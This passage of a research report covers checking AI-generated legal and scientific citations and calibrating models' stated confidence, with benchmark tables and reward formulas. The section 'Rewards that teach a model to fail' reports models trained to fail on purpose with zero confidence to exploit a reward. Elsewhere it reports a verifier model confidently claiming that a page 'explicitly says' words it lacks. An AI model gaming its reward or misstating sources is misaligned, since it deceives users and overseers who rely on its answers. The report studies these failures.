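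Ding and colleagues counted an answer as checked if someone moved the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address. By this generous definition, people checked 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. More people checked at least once when they saw five citations per answer (59 of 101) than one (24 of 96). Checked answers had lower trust ratings, which could be because checking reduced trust or because people checked answers they already doubted.

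People also seem to report more checking than they do. In the medical experiment, Kim and colleagues recorded clicks on links for 31% to 35% of answers, depending on the group. Yet in 64% to 72% of cases, people said they had based their final answer partly on reading the linked sources. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One person reported assuming that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

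### Experts and law students

These experiments tested general samples of adults, so they don't show how a practising lawyer or doctor would respond. Professionals might recognise an error from memory or know where to look for a better source. But their training doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors, as the many court rulings about licensed lawyers show.

The closest evidence on expertise from the experiments concerns education and self-rated knowledge. In Li and Aral's study, references increased trust more among people without a college degree. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how well they would do on each subject themselves. Those who expected to get more than half of the questions right were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers (AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest), but feeling knowledgeable about a subject is very different from practising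 in it.

John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they had come across fake case citations from AI and how often they checked AI citations against a reliable law report. They published the results in August 2026 with their test of chatbots on contract law. The 160 students who had come across several fakes averaged 4.2 out of 5 for checking, compared with 2.8 for the 80 who had come across none. The paper gives no average for the 140 who had come across fakes occasionally. More than 80% of all the students knew that submitting invented cases could lead to penalties for contempt of court, but 71% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

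John and colleagues suggest that encounters with fake cases may make students more careful, but acknowledge that their data can't establish this. It is at least as plausible that checking leads students to find fakes, since a student who never looks up a case will rarely discover that it's fake and may honestly report having met none. A third factor, such as using AI for more serious work, could also expose students to more fakes and give them more reason to check. Because the survey questioned each student only once, it can't show whether the encounters or the checking came first.

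The researchers recruited a *convenience sample*, meaning students who were easy to reach, so the results may not apply to law students in general. They also report no significance test and no measure of how widely the scores varied within each group.

An experiment could test the explanation by showing a fake citation to a random half of the students and recording how often each half checks later answers. Ding and colleagues found a small hint that the effect might be weak, since people who had moved the mouse over a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers significantly less.

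The survey asked about checking citations against law reports, which a student could do without reading the cases. Even a student with a high checking score might therefore miss misapplied citations.

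## Can misapplied citations be caught automatically?

Few readers open the sources behind an answer, so a program that checked citations against their sources could prevent a lot of harm. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that by October 2026, 933 of the 2,203 court matters in Charlotin's database involved a real authority cited for a point it does not support.

Finding these errors requires a *verifier*, which is a person, program or model that checks whether a cited passage supports a claim. Current models nearly always detect citations to completely unrelated sources. They are much less reliable when the source is on the right subject, which is when readers most need help.

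### The steps of a full check

1. **Isolate the claim.** A sentence may make several claims and cite a source for only one of them. The checker works out which words depend on the citation, including anything in quotation marks.
2. **Confirm that the source exists.** A database lookup compares the name, reference number, court and year with a record.
3. **Open the cited passage.** The checker reads the pinpoint page and enough of the surrounding text to see, for instance, whether the judge or one of the parties is making the point.
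4. **Judge support.** The checker decides whether the passage gives sufficient reason for this specific claim.
5. **Check that the source is still valid and applies.** For a court decision, this means looking for later rulings and comparing the court, date and facts with the case at hand. For a drug trial, it means comparing the participants with the patient.

The second step exposes fabricated citations, and the third and fourth expose misreadings. Application errors usually appear only at the fifth step. The experiments described below test only the first four steps, so even a perfect score would not show that a model detects when a court has overruled a case.

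### Right case, wrong page

Verma isolated the fourth step. Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited source, and had to decide whether the citation was "on point" and explain why. If the citation gave a specific page, the model received only that page, so it did not have to search.

The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and several hundred from legal briefs. Verma altered them in three ways:

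- In the easy version, the new citation came from an unrelated document.
- In the medium version, it named another case that the same opinion had cited shortly before. Verma could make this change only in court opinions, because the collection of briefs lacked the preceding paragraphs.
- In the hard version, the case stayed the same and only the page number changed.

Verma tested 14 configurations of 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, running GPT-5.4 both with and without extended reasoning. The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the cases from the same opinion. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs. The figures for briefs are less precise because that collection had only 145 citations with pinpoints.

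| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Good citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Good citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 35% | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 12% | 77% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% | 13% | 82% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 54% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% | 83% | 12% |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, but mainly because it flagged so many citations. It also rejected a third of the good citations in the opinions and half of those in briefs. Claude Opus 4.6 raised few false alarms but missed many errors.

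One of the altered citations was to *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, a decision about warnings to investors. The passage quoted the words "statements must be analyzed in context" from page 364 of the case. Verma changed the page to 371, where the court describes intense competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the case "explicitly says" a court must consider an alleged misrepresentation in context, but page 371 contains no such statement.

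In about two-thirds of GPT-5's misses, the explanation likewise used the phrase "expressly states" or "explicitly says" for something that was not on the page. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it. The verifier had confidently misread a real source, which is the kind of error it was supposed to detect.

The model may have relied on memory of the case instead of the text on the page. In another miss, GPT-5 put the central holding of *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, an age-discrimination case, on a page that does not contain it. The correct pinpoint was three pages earlier. Verma did not test whether the model was relying on memory, but if it was, hiding the case name from the verifier might help.

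Two details suggest that the models did slightly better than their scores. In 8% of the cases where GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the passage contained a quotation, the quoted words did appear on that page, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept the citation. Three legal analysts checked a sample, and their judgments matched Verma's intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

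Wrong pages are among the less harmful misreadings, so they matter here mainly as a test of whether a model can tell a passage that supports a claim from one that only shares its topic. In a much smaller test, Verma replaced the cited case with one that the court in the original case had criticised or *distinguished*, meaning that it had explained why the case did not apply. Verma suggests that these swaps may be even harder to detect than wrong pages, but the models caught 68% to 100% of them, a higher share than they caught of the wrong pages in opinions. The test had fewer than 40 altered citations of each type, too few to settle whether the swaps are harder or easier to detect.

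### A stricter prompt

Verma then rewrote the prompt to target these failures, instructing the model to check that any quoted words appear on the page and that the page supports the specific claim. Verma also instructed it not to write "expressly states" unless it could find the claimed words or a close paraphrase, and included an example of a wrong page from the right case.

Every model caught more wrong pages, with gains of 10 to 28 percentage points in court opinions and 7 to 36 in briefs. GPT-5 improved by 14 points on passages with quotations and by 11 on those without, so it was doing more than matching quoted words. But every model also wrongly flagged more good citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78% of the wrong pages in opinions, up from 59%, but it also flagged 36% of good citations, up from 12%.

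Verma concludes that the stricter prompt makes models more sceptical of everything rather than more selective. That describes Gemini 2.5 Flash well, but not Claude Opus 4.6, which with the stricter prompt caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions and flagged only one point more of the good citations. A prompt's usefulness may therefore depend heavily on the model.

### How false alarms accumulate

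A false-alarm rate of 14% sounds tolerable, but its effect depends on how many citations are wrong to begin with. Suppose a law firm checks 1,000 citations in its briefs and 50 of them have the wrong page. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 caught 77.0% of wrong pages in briefs and flagged 14.4% of good citations. At those rates:

wrong citations caught = 50 × 0.770 = 38.5

good citations flagged = 950 × 0.144 = 136.8

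share of flags that are right = 38.5 / (38.5 + 136.8) = 22%

Nearly four out of five flags would be false alarms. If 500 of the 1,000 citations were wrong, a checker with the same error rates would produce 385 correct flags and only 72 false alarms, so 84% of its flags would be right. Testing a checker on a set with many wrong citations can therefore make it look far more useful than it would be on a careful lawyer's brief.

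| Checker | Wrong citations caught, out of 50 | Good citations flagged, out of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 39 | 137 | 22% |
| GPT-5, stricter prompt | 46 | 214 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary prompt | 27 | 51 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 39 | 67 | 36% |

With GPT-5, the stricter prompt would catch seven more errors but raise 77 more false alarms. With Claude, it would catch about twelve more errors and raise 16 more false alarms. Claude with the stricter prompt would catch as many errors as GPT-5 with the ordinary one, with half the false alarms. Claude looks like the weaker verifier if one compares only how many wrong pages each model caught with the ordinary prompt.

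Even the 22% checker would be worth having if the firm followed up on its flags. About 12 of the roughly 825 citations it passed would be wrong, an error rate of 1.4% instead of 5%. A needless check takes a few minutes, while a missed error could lead to sanctions. But lawyers who keep finding false flags may stop checking new ones carefully.

### When the checker has to find the source

Verma's models were given the cited page, but in practice a checker has to find it. The May 2026 version of *Who Checks the Citations?* tests models on the whole search. Its dataset contains 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts before 2022, and the researchers inserted errors into half of the excerpts. Another 300 entries contain statements by older language models about what a case decided. The model is not told which citation is suspect, or whether any is, and has to return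 the exact words that are wrong.

The researchers gave five models tools for looking up citations in CourtListener, searching the text of an opinion and searching the web. Each model could take up to 30 steps per excerpt and kept a running list of what it had confirmed. On the 390 test entries, GPT-5 did best. Its *recall*, the share of errors it caught, was 82.8%, and its *precision*, the share of its flags that were right, was 47.6%. The F1 score combines the two:

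F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 60.5%

Without the tools, GPT-5's recall was 63.1% and its F1 was 51.1%. The other models also caught more errors with tools, but sometimes their precision fell enough to lower their F1. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall, for example, rose from 46% to 65%, while its precision fell from 28% to 20%.

GPT-5 caught every non-existent case and 97% of the mismatched case names. It caught only 18.2% of the wrong pinpoints. A June revision of *Who Checks the Citations?* gives different figures for the same model:

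| GPT-5 with search tools | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pinpoints caught | 18.2% | 52.8% |
| Misquotes caught | 82.6% | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content caught | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| All errors caught | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| F1 | 60.5% | 55.0% |

Both versions tested GPT-5, so a newer model can't explain the jump in pinpoints. The lower F1 implies that precision fell to about 41%, so detection rose but a larger share of the flags were false alarms.

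Pinpoint citations are hard to check partly because the official page numbers come from commercial publishers and are often missing from free databases. GPT-5 caught 77% of the wrong pages in briefs when Verma supplied the page, which suggests that missing information accounts for much of the 18.2% figure. But the tests also differ in other ways, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the effect of missing information.

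Closed databases also cause false alarms. The test included 129 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, often because they used reference numbers from Westlaw or Lexis. GPT-5 flagged 24% of them and the smaller model Qwen3.5-27B flagged 66%, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof that the citation was fabricated.

Avoiding this mistake can take a lot of work, as it did with a citation to *Alamar Ranch v. County of Boise*. GPT-5 searched for the Westlaw number three times and also tried the case name and docket number, but found nothing. At the twentieth step, it searched the web for the sentence the brief attributed to the court and found the judge's order on a government website. The sentence differed by one word, with "developer" in the order and "requester" in the brief, and GPT-5 reasonably accepted the paraphrase. It could not check the cited page number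 because the government's copy does not show Westlaw's page numbers.

Someone with a commercial subscription could have settled the question much faster. People without lawyers are the least likely to have a subscription, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 per search. In Canada, by contrast, a single free database covers judgments from every court.

The 84.0% for misrepresented content is probably too optimistic. Most of those examples appear to come from the 300 statements by older models, only 42 of which were correct. A verifier that flagged all 300 would catch every error and be right 86% of the time. The older models also stated the holdings without reading the opinions, so many of their errors may be cruder than a lawyer's slight overstatement of a real holding.

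Length is also a problem. GPT-5 used all 30 steps on 37% of the excerpts, and running out of steps caused a quarter of the misses the researchers analysed. The typical excerpt contains two citations, while the longest brief in the original collection has more than 1,000.

### Detecting an error and naming it

*How Are Citations Wrong?* reports much higher scores on VeriCite, its dataset of scientific citations. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a citing sentence and a passage from the cited paper, and had to label the citation as correct or assign it to one of the nine error categories. All eight had an F1 above 89% when scored only on separating correct citations from incorrect ones, and the best reached 97%. When they also had to name the error, the best score was 60%, from the open model Qwen-3.5, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%.

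These are *macro-F1* scores, which average the F1 of each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Both sets of scores come from the same answers. A model that mistook an over-generalization for a claim with partial evidence lost credit only on the second measure.

Models almost always recognised passages that had nothing to do with the claim, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.99. The scores were 0.28 to 0.53 for over-generalizations, 0.19 to 0.43 for partial evidence, and 0.17 to 0.52 for claims that were too specific. Letting the models reason before answering raised their scores for naming the type of error by 13 points on average, but their scores for telling correct from incorrect by only 1.4. Sometimes a model silently corrected a wrong name or garbled term and then judged the corrected sentence, as an attentive human reader might, although a verifier is supposed to report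 the mistake.

A reviewer can act on a flag without knowing its category, so a program with the lower scores can still be useful. The scores matter more if the program has to explain or repair the citation. Narrowing an over-generalized claim is usually easy, but a claim with only partial evidence needs another source. People also find some categories hard to tell apart. When two annotators labelled the same two small samples, their agreement beyond chance was 0.76 on one and 0.63 on the other, where 1 would be perfect.

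### Why the scores are so far apart

The tests gave the models different amounts of help, so a score above 89% in science and a detection rate of 37% to 61% in law do not show that scientific citations are easier to check. VeriCite's models received a short passage chosen to go with the claim, and Verma's received a page. The models with search tools had to identify the citations, find the opinions and locate the relevant text.

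The errors are also largely artificial, and their difficulty depends on how the researchers made them. In VeriCite, 431 of the 949 incorrect citations are in the "no evidence" category, the easiest for models. Verma's hard examples keep the right case but change the page, which removes the most obvious clue. Nobody knows which mix of errors best resembles those that language models make in ordinary use.

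Finally, researchers define "support" differently. VeriCite treats partial support as an error. Verma instructed models that ambiguous or indirect references generally mean a citation is not on point. A lawyer arguing by analogy might accept a citation that fails either standard.

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied five verifiers to the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. Depending on the verifier, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

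Human labels on a separate set of 208 scientific claims show that most of that difference comes from stricter verifiers rejecting supported claims. The lenient verifier accepted 90% of the supported claims but flagged only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest flagged 97% of the unsupported claims but also rejected three-quarters of the supported ones. A high rate of "unsupported" citations may therefore mostly mean that the verifier is rejecting good citations.

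Three of the verifiers also judged the same 300 citations from the AI-written answers. They mostly agreed about which citations were supported, but their agreement about which to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30. An agreement of 0.30 means, for example, that if two verifiers each flagged ten citations, they would have three in common. A user who switched verifiers would therefore get a largely different list of flagged citations.

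### Choosing how many errors to catch

Goo and colleagues propose a way to set a verifier's strictness. The verifier scores each citation by how likely the passage is to support it, and the user flags every citation that scores at or below a threshold. To choose the threshold, people first identify some unsupported citations, and the verifier scores them.

Suppose there are 19 such citations, and the user sets the threshold at the 18th-lowest score. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 positions around the other 19. In 18 of those positions, it is no higher than the threshold, so the verifier flags it with a probability of at least 90%. For n known examples and an acceptable miss rate α, the threshold is the kth-lowest score, where

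k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This works with a mediocre verifier, but only if the new errors resemble the known ones. Goo and colleagues chose a threshold that caught 90% of the errors in a set where the unsupported passages were unrelated parts of the same paper. The same threshold caught 37% of 71 harder examples, where the passages were on topic but people had judged them not to support the claims. Catching 90% of the harder examples required a threshold that would flag about 46% of the citations in the AI-written answers. Many errors in practice probably fall between the two sets, but misreadings of on-topic passages are closer to the harder one.

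Goo and colleagues also compared their verifier's verdicts with whether biomedical studies had reached a "yes" or "no" conclusion. The two agreed almost exactly as often as chance would predict. This is expected, because whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true.

### Asking a second model

Another approach is to accept an answer only when two models agree. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to pick the matching holding from a list of five or answer that none of them matches. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

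Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 items. Demir also tested four decision models, which only choose among the options. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of those items. But it also answered "none" in 26% of the items that did contain the right holding, while no language model did so in more than 8%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the language models, had half as many wrong citations when its answers were accepted only if a decision model agreed. The other answers went to a person for review. The checker probably needs to be a different kind of model from the one it checks. For the bankruptcy case *In re Bernal*, all six language models chose the same wrong holding, but three of the four decision models correctly chose none. Comparing the language models' answers with each other would not have caught this error.

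### Requiring exact quotations

A simpler safeguard is to make the model quote the words it relies on, then have an ordinary program, rather than a language model, search for them in the source. The search must allow for brackets, ellipses and scanning errors. This check would have caught the invented quotation from *Zubulake* and the *Trump Casino* citation. It would probably have caught most of GPT-5's other missed pages that came with a quotation, since the quoted words were nearly always absent.

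The requirement has to cover paraphrases too. The Delaware lawyers' corrected brief kept the false statements but removed the quotation marks, so a program that checked only quoted text would have passed it more easily than the original.

Exact quotations do little against application errors. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) does contain a 30-day deadline, so the misleading advice about appealing against the Department of Veterans Affairs could quote it word for word. An answer can also quote an overruled decision, a judge's passing remark, or a trial whose participants differed greatly from the patient. The quotation can make such an answer more persuasive, because the reader can see that the words are real.

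### Linking each claim to a passage

Some systems attach a source, or a link to a specific passage, to each sentence. A link to a passage saves the reader from searching a long document, but the model may choose a passage that doesn't support the sentence. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model on a laptop write research briefs that were meant to cite a source for each sentence. Even when the model received the right papers, an automatic judge found support for at most 58% of the cited claims. More than half of the sentences had no citation.

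When the model had the right papers, showing it 1,500 characters of each instead of 400 raised the supported share from 37% to 58%. Larger models would probably do better overall, but the result agrees with the finding that research agents overstate fewer conclusions when they receive full documents.

A program can also try to repair a bad link. Goo and colleagues' system looks for another passage that shares words with the claim, then has the verifier judge it before moving the link. Ranking passages by shared words put the right one first 69% of the time. The verifier is essential because a passage that contradicts a claim uses much the same vocabulary as one that supports it. On real answers, most of the flagged claims had no support in any available passage, so the system had no better passage to link to.

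Passage links have the same weaknesses as quotations, and they can also cause readers to miss nearby text. A link to Rule 4(a)(1)(A) takes the reader directly to the 30-day deadline, but the exception for federal agencies is in the next subparagraph. Displaying the surrounding text would help in that example, but not if the missing fact were in a later judgment, another country's law or the patient's medical record.

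### Human checking with free court records

Hicks, writing for the Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, recommends a different check for each kind of mistake. The project's free Citation Lookup tool looks up the case for one citation at a time, and developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. To catch a real case cited for a point it does not support, Hicks recommends "a careful read of the cited case".

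People also make mistakes when checking citations. In Verma's sample, one of the three analysts agreed with the intended labels for only 70% of the citations from briefs, although there were just 23 of these and some of the labels may have been wrong. But a person can compare the source with the facts of the client's case, which none of the tested programs attempted.

Free records also leave a gap at this last step. Lawyers use a *citator*, a service that tracks how later decisions treat earlier ones, to find out whether a later court has overruled a case. The established citators require a paid subscription, but the Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it against examples prepared with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Even a citator can miss an error like the one in Lexis+ AI's abortion answer, where the cited case was still valid but the rule was not.

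## What makes a model's stated confidence more accurate?

A checker can flag a misapplied citation only after the model has written it. If the model's stated confidence were accurate, readers would know which claims to check first. Researchers have tried to improve stated confidence with prompts, extra training and new rewards, mostly using exam and trivia questions. With most of these methods, a model makes about as many errors as before but states them less confidently.

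### Estimating confidence before answering

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging how likely it is to be right. They showed three models from 2024 ten multiple-choice questions at a time and asked each model how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. A separate prompt then asked for the answers.

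The table compares this method with two others on very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The figures are expected calibration errors (ECE) in percentage points, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | Confidence stated with each answer | Ten answers, then an estimate | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 38.6 | 16.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 49.1 | 50.2 | 16.1 |
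| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 28.1 | 15.7 |

The last two columns are the fairest to compare because both methods use one estimate per ten questions. Leaving out the answers cut the error by 12 to 34 points, while accuracy hardly changed.

On easy questions, the method had the opposite effect for two of the models. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet got about nine in ten college biology questions right, and estimating first raised their calibration error from 1.4 and 4.2 points, respectively, to 17.1 points each, because their confidence was now too low. Their estimates differed little between easy and hard questions, so the method mostly lowered their confidence regardless of difficulty. GPT-4o's estimates followed difficulty more closely. The paper reports that the method cut GPT-4o's average calibration error by 58%, but its subject-by-subject results give 43% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude, so the table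 of averages seems to have swapped the two models.

The method is limited for citations because an estimate that seven out of ten answers are right doesn't show which three to distrust, and a model can't judge whether a source supports a claim before it has chosen the source. A user would do better to ask the model about the finished citation, perhaps presenting it as someone else's work.

In the same study, the popular prompt to answer as an expert led models to state more confidence than a prompt to answer as a layman, although their accuracy was similar. The "Senior Jurist" prompt in the test on Indian contract law may have had the same effect.

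### Telling a model not to guess

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested a more direct instruction on legal citations. They described the legal situation behind each of 1,000 American court opinions and asked 21 models to name, from memory, the cases the court had cited. Some questions listed part of the citations and asked for the rest. All the models scored below 7 out of 100 on both kinds of question.

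The researchers then asked three open models the same 9,798 questions with and without an extra instruction. The instruction began, "If you are not certain about the exact legal citation, do not guess," and told the model to say instead that it could not verify the citation. The table shows how many of the failed answers still named a specific authority.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
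|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 62.7% |

The instruction reduced misleading answers by 1.7 to 37.3 percentage points, entirely because the models declined to answer more often. Their citations were still almost always wrong. Llama-3.1-8B declined 37% of the questions, but the cases it did name were no more reliable than before.

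Because these models could recall almost none of the citations, nearly every refusal was correct. The test therefore can't show how many good citations a model that could recall more of them would withhold under the same instruction. Chen and colleagues also count as wrong any case the court did not cite, even if it exists and supports the point. The answers they classify as misleading therefore include fabricated citations, misapplied ones and possibly some usable ones.

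### Asking the same question several times

A program can estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. The program asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and measures how often the answers agree. If four out of five answers to the tenant's question are "thirty days", the estimated confidence is 80%.

A program can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. This works well for random errors. If a model misreads a statute one time in five, independently on each attempt, five attempts will all be wrong only about once in 3,000 times. But if something in the statute leads the model to the same misreading every time, all five attempts agree and the program reports 100%. The 30-day rule for federal appeals could easily have this effect, because a model that overlooks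 the exception for federal agencies will keep answering "30 days".

Asking a model the same question several times has had mixed results at best. Xu and colleagues combined the agreement among three answers with the confidence stated for each. On the hardest science questions, calibration errors were 44 to 57 points, worse than when the model was asked once. *NOVA*, the study of stated confidence in retrieval-augmented generation, averaged the confidence a model stated each time it gave its most frequent answer. Across four open models, three attempts reduced the average ECE only from 0.405 to 0.395. Neither study tested agreement alone, but both suggest that repetition helps little when a model is confidently wrong in the same way each time.

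Asking a chatbot the same question several times may still help identify citations for which the model's confidence is low. If it names a different case each time, a lawyer has good reason to check all of them, but getting the same case each time is much weaker evidence that the citation is sound.

### Training a model to report its own consistency

Agreement can also serve as training material. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, used it to *fine-tune* two models, which means training them further on examples of the desired behaviour. The procedure was as follows:

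1. The model answers each training question several times. The researchers record its most common answer and the share of attempts that gave it.
2. They work out how often answers with that much agreement are right.
3. The model learns to give its most common answer with that accuracy as its stated confidence. If unanimous answers are right 80% of the time, for example, it learns to state about 80% for them.

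After training, the model needs only one attempt to produce both an answer and a confidence level. The second step adjusts the average confidence to account for consistent mistakes, but it can't identify which answers are mistaken. An answer based on a source that the model always misreads gets the same 80% confidence as every other unanimous answer.

The researchers trained on academic multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and trivia. On new questions of the same kinds, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.42–0.75 to 0.04–0.08. The initial errors were unusually high, though. An overconfident model with an error of 0.75 can get at most about a quarter of its answers right, so the model was probably answering the school mathematics questions without working them out.

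Its results on unfamiliar subjects are more useful for professional questions. The researchers tested a second skill, picking which of two questions the model is more likely to answer correctly. The table shows how each kind of training affected the calibration error of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence.

| New questions | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
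|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cases | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Legal reasoning | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Training the model to state its confidence made its stated confidence more accurate on medical and legal tests, neither of which was used in training. It did not reliably make the model better at comparing questions, and training it to compare questions did little for its stated confidence. Training on both skills gave the best results in medicine and law. Llama 3.1 70B also stated its confidence more accurately after training on both, but it compared questions no better than after comparison training alone.

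Sorting right answers from wrong ones remained difficult. With both kinds of training, the AUROC (0.50 for guessing) rose from 0.58 to 0.66 for legal questions and from 0.71 to 0.79 for medical questions. Accuracy stayed about the same, as expected when a model learns from its own most common answers.

The legal test is unusually relevant to misapplied citations. One question is whether *Nationwide Mut. Ins. Co. v. Cosenza* can be cited for the statement that exclusions in an insurance policy are read strictly against the insurer. But the question names the case without providing its text, and the published result is an average over 25 legal tasks, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence became more accurate on questions about citations.

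### Paying for honest confidence

Training by reward tends to make models overconfident when only the answer counts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the stated confidence counts too. The model writes an answer and a confidence c, and receives

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part subtracted is the squared error from the Brier score.

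Suppose the model's best answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. If it states 0.6, a right answer earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and a wrong one costs 0.6² = 0.36. If it states 0.95, a right answer earns slightly more, 0.9975, but a wrong one costs 0.9025. The average rewards are:

stating 0.60: 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36

stating 0.95: 0.6 × 0.9975 − 0.4 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.24

A reward for correctness alone averages 0.6 in both cases, so expressing doubt does not raise the model's reward. Under the new reward, a model whose answer has probability p of being right averages p² if it states p as its confidence. The average reward is therefore highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its confidence accurately.

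Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the examples lacked both paragraphs needed for the answer, and another third lacked one. Training for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the new reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself, since asking the model trained for correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its error only to 0.34.

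The missing paragraphs make this experiment relevant to systems that cite retrieved documents, but the reward depended only on the final answer. If the model drew the right answer from its earlier training, it earned full credit even when none of the paragraphs supported it. A model trained this way could learn to express confidence in the kind of answer that the Stanford researchers called misgrounded.

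More accurate confidence can also improve a model's answers indirectly. Damani and colleagues generated several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. The answers chosen this way were more accurate than those chosen by a simple majority.

### Results on unfamiliar questions

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (October 2026) retested this reward on other models and added a second confidence score for the reasoning behind the answer. The table covers questions, including trivia and difficult science, that differ from those used in training. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error.

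| Study and model | Reward for correctness alone | Damani reward | Lee and Lee's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 | – |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 47.2%, 0.48 | 51.0%, 0.22 | 51.6%, 0.17 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 40.5%, 0.53 | 42.1%, 0.28 | 43.3%, 0.19 |

The Damani reward roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar questions in all three models, without lowering accuracy. But an error above 0.2 is still large, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Neither study tested legal or medical questions.

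The reward reduced accuracy on mathematics, the type of question used in training. The Llama model's accuracy was 59.5% with the ordinary reward, 52.1% with the Damani reward and 56.7% with Lee and Lee's version.

Lee and Lee's reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound, which limits the value of a separate reasoning score for citations, where a true conclusion can rest on a bad argument. When the final answer is right, the model gets the highest reward by stating full confidence in both the answer and the reasoning. A model that correctly described the law on same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda* would therefore learn to be confident in its argument as well. To fix this, someone would have to grade whether the cited source supports the answer and include that grade in the reward.

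### Rewards that teach a model to fail

The balance between correctness and calibration in the reward matters, because a model rewarded only through the Brier penalty could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model this way, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Such a model may answer "Unknown" and state 0% confidence.

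Adding a point for correctness solves the problem only if the penalty is not too heavy. Suppose a developer doubles the penalty. An honest model with a 0.4 chance of being right then earns, on average,

0.4 − 2 × (0.4 × 0.6) = −0.08

while a deliberate failure with zero confidence earns 0. The model does better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below one half. In the experiment, doubling the penalty reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on questions with all the necessary documents, from 42% to 23% on harder ones, and from 20% to 10% on the hardest.

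Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this incentive, and the original Damani reward is one of them. They also connected the Damani reward to the proposal to grade tests by penalising wrong answers according to a confidence threshold. A model's average score under those penalties would exactly equal the Damani reward if the examiner drew the threshold at random, favouring low thresholds, and the model answered whenever its stated confidence exceeded the threshold.

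Developers can also choose whether a model should err toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Some of the safe rewards penalize overconfidence more heavily, and models trained with them generally became less overconfident. Such rewards could suit a legal research tool, where a missed error usually does more harm than an unnecessary check. The researchers tested only small models, on general questions and mathematics.

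### When the model can search

Search usually makes a model more accurate, but it can also make the model surer of its remaining mistakes. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a search tool. On one set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 16% without search to 43% after the model was trained to use it. On questions the model got wrong both with and without search, its average confidence rose from 88% to 95%. By contrast, a tool for running code lowered confidence in wrong answers to one set of competition math problems from 97% to 87%.

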